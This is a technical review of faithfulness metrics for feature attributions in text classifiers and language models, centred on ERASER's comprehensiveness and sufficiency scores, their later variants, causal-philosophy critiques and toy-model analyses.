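DeYoung and colleagues tested two groups of simple models to give others a starting point. The first group consists of select-then-predict models. Because they regarded these models as faithful by construction, they reported only how accurate the models were and how well their rationales agreed with people's.

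One model uses a BERT network to select text, which it passes to a second BERT network. On FEVER its token F1 was 0.812, close to the 0.871 that people scored when compared with each other. On BoolQ it scored 0.134, against 0.617 for people. In most of the datasets the first network could select only whole sentences, which may suit FEVER better than some of the others.

The researchers also tried a 2016 design by Tao Lei and colleagues, in which the two parts are trained together. They trained one version on both human rationales and labels, and another on labels alone. On FEVER, the two versions had nearly equal task F1 scores of 0.719 and 0.718, but the token F1 of their rationales was 0.234 with human rationales in training and 0.000 without them. DeYoung and colleagues observed more generally that agreement with human rationales did not seem strongly correlated with task performance.

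No design suited all seven datasets. BERT can process only 512 tokens at once, far fewer than a trial report contains, and a model that selects whole sentences is little use when the rationale is two or three words. The researchers hoped the benchmark would encourage models that adapt to different lengths.

### Results for attribution methods

The second group consists of classifiers that read the whole text. For five datasets, they combined BERT with an LSTM and an attention layer. For the two datasets with the longest texts, they used simpler GloVe vectors instead of BERT. The researchers ranked the tokens by attention weight, gradient and LIME score, and compared these rankings with an average over ten random ones. Each cell shows comprehensiveness (higher is better) and then sufficiency (lower is better), both as AOPC averages.

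| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
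| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on every dataset except Evidence Inference, where the gradient did better on both. On e-SNLI, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.437, compared with 0.105 for attention and 0.081 for random scores. LIME also uses deletion to compute its scores, which may explain part of that lead.

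Attention did little better than chance on most datasets. On FEVER, its comprehensiveness was 0.037, against 0.034 for a random ranking, and its sufficiency was the same as random. On e-SNLI, its sufficiency was worse than random, at 0.583 against 0.487, meaning that the classifier's confidence in its prediction fell more when it was given only the words with the most attention than when it was given only randomly chosen words. Movie Reviews was the exception, with a sufficiency of 0.097 for attention and 0.330 for random.

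Yet attention agreed well with people on the two datasets with the longest texts. On BoolQ its AUPRC was 0.525, while the gradient, LIME and random scores were between 0.072 and 0.074. Attention's comprehensiveness on BoolQ was only 0.010. DeYoung and colleagues took the overall pattern as support for earlier findings that attention may give plausible but unfaithful explanations.

However, BoolQ is weak evidence for that reading. The classifier's F1 score on the task was 0.471, about what random guessing would achieve on yes/no questions. No method scored above 0.028 on comprehensiveness, probably because the classifier made little use of the article, so no method could find words that mattered much to its predictions. DeYoung and colleagues noted that the methods hardly differed when the model was poor at its task.

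The e-SNLI results are more informative because that classifier had an F1 score of 0.960. On that dataset, attention did much worse than LIME on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and its AUPRC of 0.395 was lower than the gradient's 0.416 and LIME's 0.513. On Movie Reviews, where the classifier's F1 score was 0.970, attention had the best AUPRC, 0.417, but LIME did better on comprehensiveness and very slightly better on sufficiency.

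The random column is also needed to interpret any score. A sufficiency of 0.097 would be excellent on Movie Reviews, where random words score 0.330, but poor on BoolQ, where they score 0.005.

### What its creators claimed for it

DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question" and did not claim that their own metrics were necessarily the best. They planned a public ranking of models but preferred to call it a "results board" because they did not want to favor any one metric. Partly because they did not consider the choice of metrics settled, they also released the test sets publicly, which benchmark designers often avoid.

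In the announcement on Salesforce's website, DeYoung and colleagues described sufficiency more loosely, as the extent to which the model "actually used" the rationale for its prediction. The formula measures only whether the rationale alone would lead the model to a similar probability. In the second version of the film review example, "acting is superb" was sufficient by this measure, but so was the rest of the review, so the score cannot show which of the two the classifier relied on when it read both. DeYoung and colleagues did add that no single metric could capture everything that makes supporting evidence good.

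### Later use under the same names

Researchers have widely adopted the two scores. Sun (2026) describes them as the common way to test the faithfulness of highlighted words, but recommends treating them as specific diagnostic tests and also considering other properties of an explanation. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applies them to rationales marked by people. *CID* (2025) applies them to tables of diabetes and heart disease data, removing columns, such as a measurement, instead of words.

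*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* stays close to the original formulas. It removes up to 16 attention layers from five language models of four to eight billion parameters, then scores explanations from LIME and a related method, Kernel SHAP, on eight datasets. The explanations often became less faithful by these scores, sometimes even when accuracy hardly changed. Some of that change may reflect the models' confidence more than the quality of the explanations, because a probability that starts lower cannot fall as far.

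Even here the scores are not comparable with the original ones, because the study averages over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. In the film review example, suppose that removing 30% of the tokens lowers the probability by 0.50 and removing 40% lowers it by 0.55. The same model with the same ranking of words would then score 0.375 instead of 0.225. The tokens also include the instructions in the prompt, so an explanation can score well because it includes words that tell the model what to do.

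Other researchers use the names "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" for different quantities. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) check whether the predicted label changes instead of measuring the change in its probability. Comprehensiveness is 1 if removing the rationale changes the label, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is 1 if the label stays the same when only the rationale remains, and 0 otherwise. They then average each score over rationales of different sizes and over all the texts. If removing the rationale lowers the predicted label's probability from 0.90 to 0.55 in a task with two labels, comprehensiveness is 0.35 in ERASER but 0 under this definition, because the label doesn't change. A higher sufficiency score is also better under this definition, unlike in ERASER.

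Language models that write free text do not choose from a short list of classes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the model's original response fixed and measures how a score for that response changes when words in the prompt change. The score is often the logarithm of the response's probability. With natural logarithms, a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.30 lowers the score by 1.10, and so does a fall from 0.009 to 0.003. The change in score can exceed 1, unlike a difference between two probabilities.

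Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, instead let the model write a new response. They choose a sentence from the original response and measure how much of its content the new one retains, for example by using another model to judge whether the new text implies it. "Generative sufficiency" is how much is retained when the prompt contains only the selected prompt sentences, and "generative comprehensiveness" is how much is retained without them. They do not subtract these values from an original score, so higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness are better, the reverse of ERASER.

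For biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rezaee and colleagues' own method scored 0.620 on sufficiency and 0.512 on comprehensiveness. The sufficiency score is fairly good on their scale, though it would be very poor in ERASER. The comprehensiveness score would be very good in ERASER, but here it means that much of the content survived when the sentences selected as important were removed. Rezaee and colleagues suggest that language models can fill such gaps from what they learned in training. They subtract the second score from the first, which gives 0.108 for their method and −0.244 for randomly chosen sentences. The random figure is probably so low because that baseline tends to select few sentences and leaves most of the prompt in place. A method can raise this combined score just by selecting more sentences.

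| Work | What the scores measure | Better comprehensiveness | Better sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | Drop in the predicted class's probability | Higher | Lower |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether the predicted label changes or stays the same | Higher | Higher |
| Shilpika and colleagues | Drop in a score for a fixed response, often its log-probability | Higher | Lower |
| Rezaee and colleagues | How much of a sentence's meaning survives in a new response | Lower | Higher |

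Software packages add further variations. EvalxNLP's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing explanations, lists a "soft" sufficiency score that perturbs the tokens outside the rationale instead of deleting them. The Python library ferret does delete tokens, but when two lengths yield the same rationale, as can happen in a short text, it counts that rationale only once in the average. Two programs can therefore report different comprehensiveness scores for the same model, text and ranking of words.

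## Conceptual analysis: what a changed or unchanged output can prove

ERASER's two scores can give conflicting results for a rationale even when the model works properly on shortened texts, as two toy models show. Each takes a text of up to three sentences, A, B and C, and gives "positive" a probability of either 0.9 or 0.2. The OR model outputs 0.9 if A or B is present, and the AND model outputs 0.9 only if both are. C affects neither model's output. Both rules cover every combination of sentences, so no input is unfamiliar.

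Both models output 0.9 for the full text. Suppose the rationale is sentence A. In the OR model, the output stays at 0.9 whether we remove A or keep only A, because one sentence is enough. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are therefore both 0, which is a failing score for comprehensiveness but a perfect one for sufficiency. In the AND model, removing A or keeping only A lowers the output to 0.2, so both scores are 0.7, which is good for comprehensiveness and bad for sufficiency.

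Each cell shows comprehensiveness and then sufficiency.

| Rationale | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| C | 0 / 0.7 | 0 / 0.7 |
| A and B | 0.7 / 0 | 0.7 / 0 |

Comprehensiveness alone cannot distinguish A from the irrelevant C in the OR model. Sufficiency alone cannot distinguish them in the AND model, where A scores badly because B is missing. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports similar results from experiments with real classifiers. Sufficiency captured the influence of the context outside the rationale, and good sufficiency scores did not predict that a rationale would help classification.

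### When the output does not change

The OR model's output stays at 0.9 when a tester removes any single sentence from its input, so by the intervention criterion the model used none of the sentences. But removing A and B together lowers the output to 0.2. The criterion therefore gives the wrong answer here, at least when the tester applies it to single sentences.

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Under the law's "but-for" test, something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree. Each is a but-for cause if the fire needed both, as in the AND model, but neither is if one alone was enough, as in the OR model.

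There is no agreed verdict on the second fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis, whose counterfactual theory is the best known, thought such symmetrical cases produce no clear judgements and so cannot test a theory. Halpern compares three versions of a formal definition. Two count the match and the lightning as separate causes, because they let the analyst suppose there was no lightning and then ask whether the fire depended on the match. The third, Halpern's own, lets the analyst hold other facts fixed only as they actually were, so it counts the match and the lightning together as the cause and each one as part of it.

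A defender of the intervention criterion could likewise apply it to groups of sentences. The OR model would then count as using the pair A and B, since changing the pair changes the output. Halpern's definition also requires a cause to be minimal, so the tester could not add C to the pair. Finding such groups is difficult in practice, because a text of 20 sentences has more than a million possible groups. A search that starts with the best single removal could not tell which sentence of the OR model's input to remove first, since every single removal scores 0.

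Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a graded alternative. A voter for the winning candidate bears less responsibility for an 11–0 result than for a 6–5 result. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the vote decisive. In the 11–0 case, five other voters would have to switch, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6 (Chockler, 2016, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*). By this measure, sentence A has a responsibility of 1 in the AND model and 1/2 in the OR model, and C has none in either. These values match the rules much better than single removals do, though finding k again requires trying combinations.

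*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) uses less computation by changing sets of tokens at once and dividing the resulting change in output equally among the tokens in each set. In the OR model, this would give A some credit from the sets that also contain B, and would give C a little from the set of all three.

Even a complete search over removals cannot always show which parts of a text a model used. Suppose two programs both follow the OR rule, but one stops if it finds A, while the other always reads both A and B before answering. Given the full text, the first program never reads B. Yet both programs produce the same output for every possible text, so no removal test on the input can tell them apart. Philosophers call a related case preemption, in which one cause produces the effect before another can. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks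 at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. To conclude that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, Halpern has to add variables for whose rock hit it. The equivalent for a language model is to look inside the network.

Researchers meet the same problem when they disable one part of a network at a time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that they will miss parts that duplicate each other's work. Some language models contain "backup heads", which take over when another part stops working, so a researcher will not find a backup until the main part is already disabled. Mueller recommends also testing what happens when an inactive part is activated. The counterpart for text is to add A to a text that contains only C. In the OR model this raises the output from 0.2 to 0.9, which shows that A matters, but in the AND model it leaves the output unchanged.

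Exact redundancy may be uncommon. Mueller concedes that several causes in a neural network usually add to each other's effects, so each has some effect of its own, and that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But testers can easily discard small effects. If the OR model gave 0.9 for both sentences and 0.85 for either one, removing A would lower the output by 0.05, and so would removing B. A tester who ignored drops below 0.1 would dismiss both sentences, although removing them together would lower the output by 0.7. Mueller adds that such omissions may not be random, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

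### When the output changes

The converse inference, from a changed output to use, works better in the toy models. Removing A changes the AND model's output, and the model does use A. But the change doesn't show that A supports "positive" by itself. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, made this point about a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was an indispensable part of one set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire. It was not enough by itself, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. It was also not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire instead.

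A word is often necessary for a label without being sufficient for it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) gives the example of "not" in the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Removing "not" may remove the contradiction, but the word alone doesn't contradict anything. A high comprehensiveness score for such a word is correct, but it doesn't show that the model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction everywhere.

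*Causes and Explanations*, which sets out an earlier version of Halpern's definition, distinguishes causes from explanations. One lit match counts as a cause of a forest fire whether or not the fire needed a second match, but it is a reasonable explanation only if one match was enough. Sufficiency is close to this notion of explanation, and comprehensiveness is close to the but-for test.

The converse can also fail outright. A third toy model counts sentences and outputs 0.9 for three or more and 0.2 for fewer. Removing A lowers its output by 0.7, and so does keeping only A. The AND model has the same scores for A, but this model's output doesn't depend on A's content. The inference fails because deleting A changed the length of the text as well as its content. A tester could discover the mistake by removing C, which also lowers this model's output by 0.7 but leaves the AND model's output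 unchanged.

### Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness in the research they surveyed. They identified but did not endorse three assumptions behind the tests that researchers used.

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
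- **The prediction assumption:** on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs is therefore unfaithful.
- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

The toy examples pose problems for all three assumptions. The two OR programs make the same predictions but compute them differently, which contradicts the model assumption. The OR model also gives 0.9 to both a text containing A and C and a text containing B and C, but the correct explanation is A for the first and B for the second. Whether this violates the prediction assumption depends on how similar the two texts are, which the assumption doesn't specify.

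Jacovi and Goldberg place erasure tests, including ERASER's two scores, under the linearity assumption. A little algebra shows what the assumption does for them. If every sentence contributed a fixed amount, removing the rationale would cost exactly what the rationale contributes, and keeping only the rationale would cost exactly what the rest contributes. The two scores would then always add up to the same total:

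comprehensiveness + sufficiency = f(y | full text) − f(y | no text)

In the toy models, that total is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency always summed to this total, a rationale with higher comprehensiveness would have lower (better) sufficiency, and the two scores would rank all rationales in the same order. For rationale A, however, the sum is 0 in the OR model and 1.4 in the AND model. A sum below the total is a sign that the rationale and the rest of the text duplicate each other, and a sum above it that the prediction depends on combining them.

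The scores require only that the rationale and the rest of the text contribute independently; words within either part may interact. In both models, A and B interact with each other but not with C, so the rationale "A and B" scores 0.7 and 0. In ordinary prose, the rationale and the rest of the text often don't contribute independently, because reviewers repeat themselves and a "not" can be some distance from the word it reverses.

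Since these assumptions almost never hold completely, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics can always find a counterexample to any explanation method. They consider it unproductive to keep proving methods unfaithful, and want criteria for when a method is faithful enough to be useful. They suggest grading faithfulness in two ways. A method might be reliable for some models and tasks, such as film reviews, but not for others, such as answering questions. Or it might be reliable for some inputs, so that a user could trust the explanation of a particular decision even if the method sometimes fails on other inputs. They leave the exact measure to future work.

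The proposal is sensible, but averaging an existing score does not implement it. Suppose that half of a test set contains both A and B, the other half contains only A, and a method always names A. With the OR model, comprehensiveness is 0 on the first half and 0.7 on the second, which averages to 0.35. Since the method named a sentence that was enough for the output every time, the 0.35 measures how repetitive the texts are. A graded measure of faithfulness would have to separate the method's faithfulness from the repetition in the texts.

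### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin and colleagues take the disagreement between scores as their starting point. They rewrite eight existing measures in a common form and find that each one makes three choices:

1. The **comparisons** are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model.
2. The **assessment** is the rule for what counts as a good response to each altered input.
3. The **aggregation** is the way of combining the assessments into one number, usually an average.

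Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in both their comparisons and their assessments. Each uses only one comparison, so neither requires averaging. AOPC keeps the assessment rule of comprehensiveness and adds comparisons at several lengths. The scheme covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, so it excludes those that retrain it.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four input features to prove that these choices matter. Adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so the example does not depend on odd behaviour. With the outputs scaled to probabilities, the full input gets 1.00, and three possible rationales score as follows.

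| Rationale | Output with only the rationale | Sufficiency | Output without the rationale | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency, while features 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so leave-one-out scoring would choose features 1 and 2 (top row), the worst of the three rationales on both of ERASER's scores. The example proves that such reversals are possible, but doesn't show that they are common.

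For models that write text, the user must also choose which words an explanation may score. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words already written help the model to predict "noir", but the English word "black" accounts for its meaning. Whether the French words may receive a score depends on whether the user wants to explain the prediction or the meaning. In tests on 120 questions with one language model, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution and the user's question 25%. These figures do not show that the question hardly mattered, because earlier words can help the model to predict a word without accounting for its meaning. Nguyen's rule for removal tests is to change only the words that the explanation is about and to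 keep everything else fixed.

### Explaining a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no measure is correct for every purpose, and that the three choices should depend on how the explanation will be used. They try this out on American loan-denial notices.

Their case is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a notice. It starts with an approved reference profile, switches each factor to the applicant's value one at a time, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order of switching. This average is called a Shapley value, a term from game theory for one participant's share of a joint result. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

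The notice has to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. Both aims favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. One method in the official guidance also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this comparison, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each measure.

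Factors are harder to rank when they interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a credit applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

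If "removing" a factor means setting it to its reference value, the best notice would also differ between ERASER's two scores. Late payments plus either half of the joint penalty would do best on comprehensiveness, because removing them takes away 7 of the 9.5 points, compared with 5.5 for late payments and inquiries. Late payments and inquiries would do best on sufficiency, because they keep 5.5 points by themselves, while late payments and a short history keep only 3.

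The aim of helping applicants to correct errors thus seems to favour removal over sharing. Shanklin and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because the opposite case is just as easy to construct. In the OR model, either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, so correcting only one changes nothing, and a method based on single corrections assigns no blame to either. The Shapley method would split the penalty equally here too, so an applicant cannot tell from its shares whether fixing one problem would be enough.

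The either-or case matters even more for discrimination, which the notices are also meant to discourage. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has a short credit history or belongs to a protected group. For an applicant to whom both apply, a notice that mentions only the credit history would have perfect sufficiency, and removing group membership alone would not change the refusal. An auditor would have to correct the credit history first and then test group membership. Given the notice's purpose, the auditor cannot rely on either of ERASER's scores in this case, but seeing why requires knowing how the factors combine.

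### Could one score be right?

One objection to choosing a score according to the explanation's purpose is that the model produced its output in one particular way, whatever that purpose is. On this view, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both imperfect measures of that process, and one may be more accurate than the other. Researchers could find out which by testing both on models whose workings they already know.

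Shanklin and colleagues reply that each score defines its own quantity, rather than measuring a shared one with different amounts of error, so the scores would still disagree even if both were measured perfectly. The toy models support this, since their scores contain no error. But the reply does not fully answer the objection. The length of a column of mercury and the resistance of a wire are different quantities too, and both are used to measure temperature. Shanklin and colleagues also include only measures that judge an explanation by the model's outputs, though they acknowledge that someone might instead require an explanation to match the internal computation. Anyone who does can treat every output-based score as indirect evidence and reasonably ask which is best.

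Another way to defend a single standard is to make it stricter. ERASER deletes the rest of the text, which is only one of many ways to change it. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) study the stronger requirement that every input containing the rationale must receive the same label. This standard is clear and does not depend on who is asking. Sentence A meets it in the OR model, because any text containing A gets 0.9.

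The strict standard is also very hard to meet. "Great" is a positive review and "not great" is a negative one, so "great" cannot guarantee a positive label, even when it is the whole review. Weinbauer and colleagues prove that a method can satisfy the strict standard on every input only if no input is contained in another with a different label. Nine of the ten datasets they examined, which covered molecules, proteins and sentiment, violated this condition. No explanation method could therefore meet the standard on every input in those nine for a classifier that fits the labels. A method can always pass the weaker deletion test by offering the whole text as its rationale, but we may learn nothing about the classifier from that result.

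Halpern had the same difficulty with causation. He knew of "no way to argue convincingly" that any definition was the right one, and hoped at most to show that a definition was useful. Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. That seems right for claims about how outputs respond to changes in the input, because "A was enough for the output" and "A was necessary for the output" are different claims, and both can be true or false of the same model. The case for a single best score is stronger when the claim is about the internal process, but researchers then have to show that the score correctly identifies that process in models where they already know it.

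## Changing how text is removed and comparing with random tokens

The toy models had only one way to remove a sentence. With real text, the tester has to choose a removal operator, such as deleting the text or replacing it with a mask token or other words, and this choice can determine which attribution method scores best.

### When the test resembles the method

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that removal tests are circular. Scoring a set of words by removing them is itself an attribution method. If the tester deletes a single word, the score is that word's leave-one-out score. A good result therefore shows that the tested method agrees with another attribution method, which nobody has shown to be faithful.

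They tested this with a BERT classifier trained on SST-2, the two-class version of the SST film-review sentences. They compared leave-one-out with two other attribution methods. Marg replaces each word with words BERT predicts as likely in that position and averages over them. HEDGE scores phrases by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding, a symbol that normally fills empty space.

| Method | Deletion test | Replacement test | Padding test |
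|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Higher scores are better in every column, and each method outscored the others on the test most similar to it. The same methods came first when the test results were summarised a second way.

However, the padding test differs from the deletion and replacement tests in more than the operator. Those two tests alter the words that a method ranks highest, while the padding test covers the words it ranks lowest, so the padding test is closer to a sufficiency test. Marg also leads by only 0.013 under replacement. Still, leave-one-out and Marg swap places when only the operator changes, which is enough to support the argument.

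Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank attribution methods at all. That goes too far when the goal is to learn what deleting words would do, because leave-one-out's advantage is then fair. The objection is much stronger when the ranking is meant to show which method best describes how the model produced its original output, because nothing about that output makes deletion a better test than replacement.

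### Human rationales and the empty text

Human rationales avoid this particular circularity because no attribution method produced them. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan used four kinds of model to score the rationales in six datasets, four from ERASER. They counted negative drops in probability as zero and subtracted the sufficiency drop from 1, so that higher is better for both scores.

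The rationales often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, a relative of BERT and the most accurate model in the study, their comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for two much simpler kinds of classifier.

Some of the failures came from annotators' mistakes. One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, and the annotator marked only the first. The classifier needed only one of them, so sufficiency was 1.0 and comprehensiveness was 0.001, much like sentence A in the OR model. Other failures came from the scores. For the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", the annotator left the rationale empty because there was no attack to mark. Its sufficiency was 0.971 because the classifier predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text.

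Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each drop with the drop for an empty input:

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / [f(y | x) − f(y | no text)]

normalised sufficiency = 1 − [f(y | x) − f(y | r)] / [f(y | x) − f(y | no text)]

They limit both results to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full film review, 0.85 for the rationale alone and 0.80 for no text. The drop of 0.05 for the rationale is small, but it is half the drop of 0.10 from removing all the text, so normalised sufficiency is only 0.5.

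The correction changed some conclusions. Rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty text. On FEVER, most of the large gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims disappeared. A similar gap on Movie Reviews remained, so the classifier's general leaning cannot explain it. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had leveled off, so a small difference between two models may only reflect when training stopped.

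The study also removed random words from each rationale, a few more at a time, and recomputed both scores. This is useful because the scores change differently in the OR and AND models. Suppose we drop A from a rationale made up of A and B. In the OR model, B alone is still sufficient, but comprehensiveness falls to zero because A is now in the remaining text. In the AND model, B alone is no longer sufficient, but comprehensiveness stays high. The sentiment and personal-attack datasets looked more like the OR model. The results for e-SNLI, where the label depends on two sentences together, were closer to the AND model.

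Sufficiency was also a poor guide to accuracy. On MultiRC, sufficiency was 0.85, and RoBERTa was more accurate with only the rationale than with the full text. On SST, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell when the model had only the rationale.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested whether sufficient rationales are the best ones to train on, using four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters. During training, they penalised a model when the attention in its last layer differed from the words that people had marked. This improved average performance on six to eight of 14 versions of the tasks, depending on the model. The clearest sign that it helped more where sufficiency was good was a correlation of −0.49 between the sufficiency drop and the improvement for BERT, but with only six datasets this is not significant (p = 0.33).

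For individual texts, though, better sufficiency sometimes went with lower accuracy. On the task where the extra training helped BERT most, its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher for the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency than for the tenth with the best. For ModernBERT, the difference was 1 point. Some of BERT's gap may come from how sufficiency is calculated, because the study appears to track the probability of the correct label. When a model is wrong, that probability starts low and cannot fall far, so the sufficiency score looks good.

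### Allowing for the model and the amount of text

Subtracting the empty-input baseline does not make scores comparable between models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with two models that each output a weighted sum of four features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both output 1 when all four features are present and 0 when none are. Because the models only add, each feature's weight is also its correct attribution.

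Now remove the features one by one, starting with the most important. The first model's output falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because that model relies mostly on one feature. (This version of AOPC averages over every removal, not over ERASER's five lengths.)

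Edin and colleagues therefore look for the removal orders with the highest and lowest possible AOPC for each text and model, and rescale:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both perfect explanations then score 1 on comprehensiveness. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, and a 12-word text has about 479 million orders. For longer texts, the search extends only the most promising orders at each step, which still took about ten minutes for a 512-token text.

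The limits varied widely among twelve real language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first but far below it for the second. Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but it rarely changed which attribution method was best for a given model. On long Yelp reviews, the Kendall correlation between the sufficiency rankings before and after rescaling was 0.97 for methods and 0.47 for models. The researchers found eleven published studies that had compared models without rescaling.

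Normalising AOPC does not resolve the objection that the metric is circular. The highest-scoring order is the best only under the same removal test with the same mask token, so a method can score close to 1 because it works similarly to that test.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, removed parts of token vectors instead of whole tokens. ERASER treats each token as either inside or outside the rationale, so two methods that choose the same tokens get the same score even if they rank those tokens differently. In the soft versions of ERASER's tests, a token with an importance of 0.8 keeps each number in its vector with probability 0.8 for sufficiency and 0.2 for comprehensiveness. Every importance score therefore affects the result, and nobody has to choose a rationale length. The altered input should also be closer to ordinary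 text, because most tokens lose only part of their vectors.

To compare the two versions, Zhao and Aletras counted how often an attribution method's explanation scored better than a random one. For comprehensiveness, this happened 53% of the time with the soft version and 39% with the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46% and 35%. The soft scores did clearly better, but choosing at random would favor the attribution method's explanation half the time. Ties may explain some of the low figures, since they count as failures and scores limited to the range from 0 to 1 will sometimes tie.

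Soft removal also introduced a bias toward attribution methods that give generally high importance scores. The sufficiency test keeps more of the text for these methods, whether or not they have found the right words. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) measured this on IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a later form of the soft scores, which keeps or blanks a token's whole vector at random. The test kept 80 words on average with random importance scores and about 20 with common gradient methods. The random scores also beat six of the seven attribution methods on sufficiency.

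Huang and Chan solve this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the average matches a fixed target. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.6. Squaring them gives 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.4. The words' ranking by score stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected amount of text. They repeat the test with targets from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as the area under a curve.

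With this correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency for both language models. But on comprehensiveness with Llama, attention and two other methods were still slightly worse than random. On SST-2, methods typically beat random scores only when the sufficiency test kept at least half of the text, or the comprehensiveness test removed more than half. Either the models need a lot of context or the methods misrank the most important words, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

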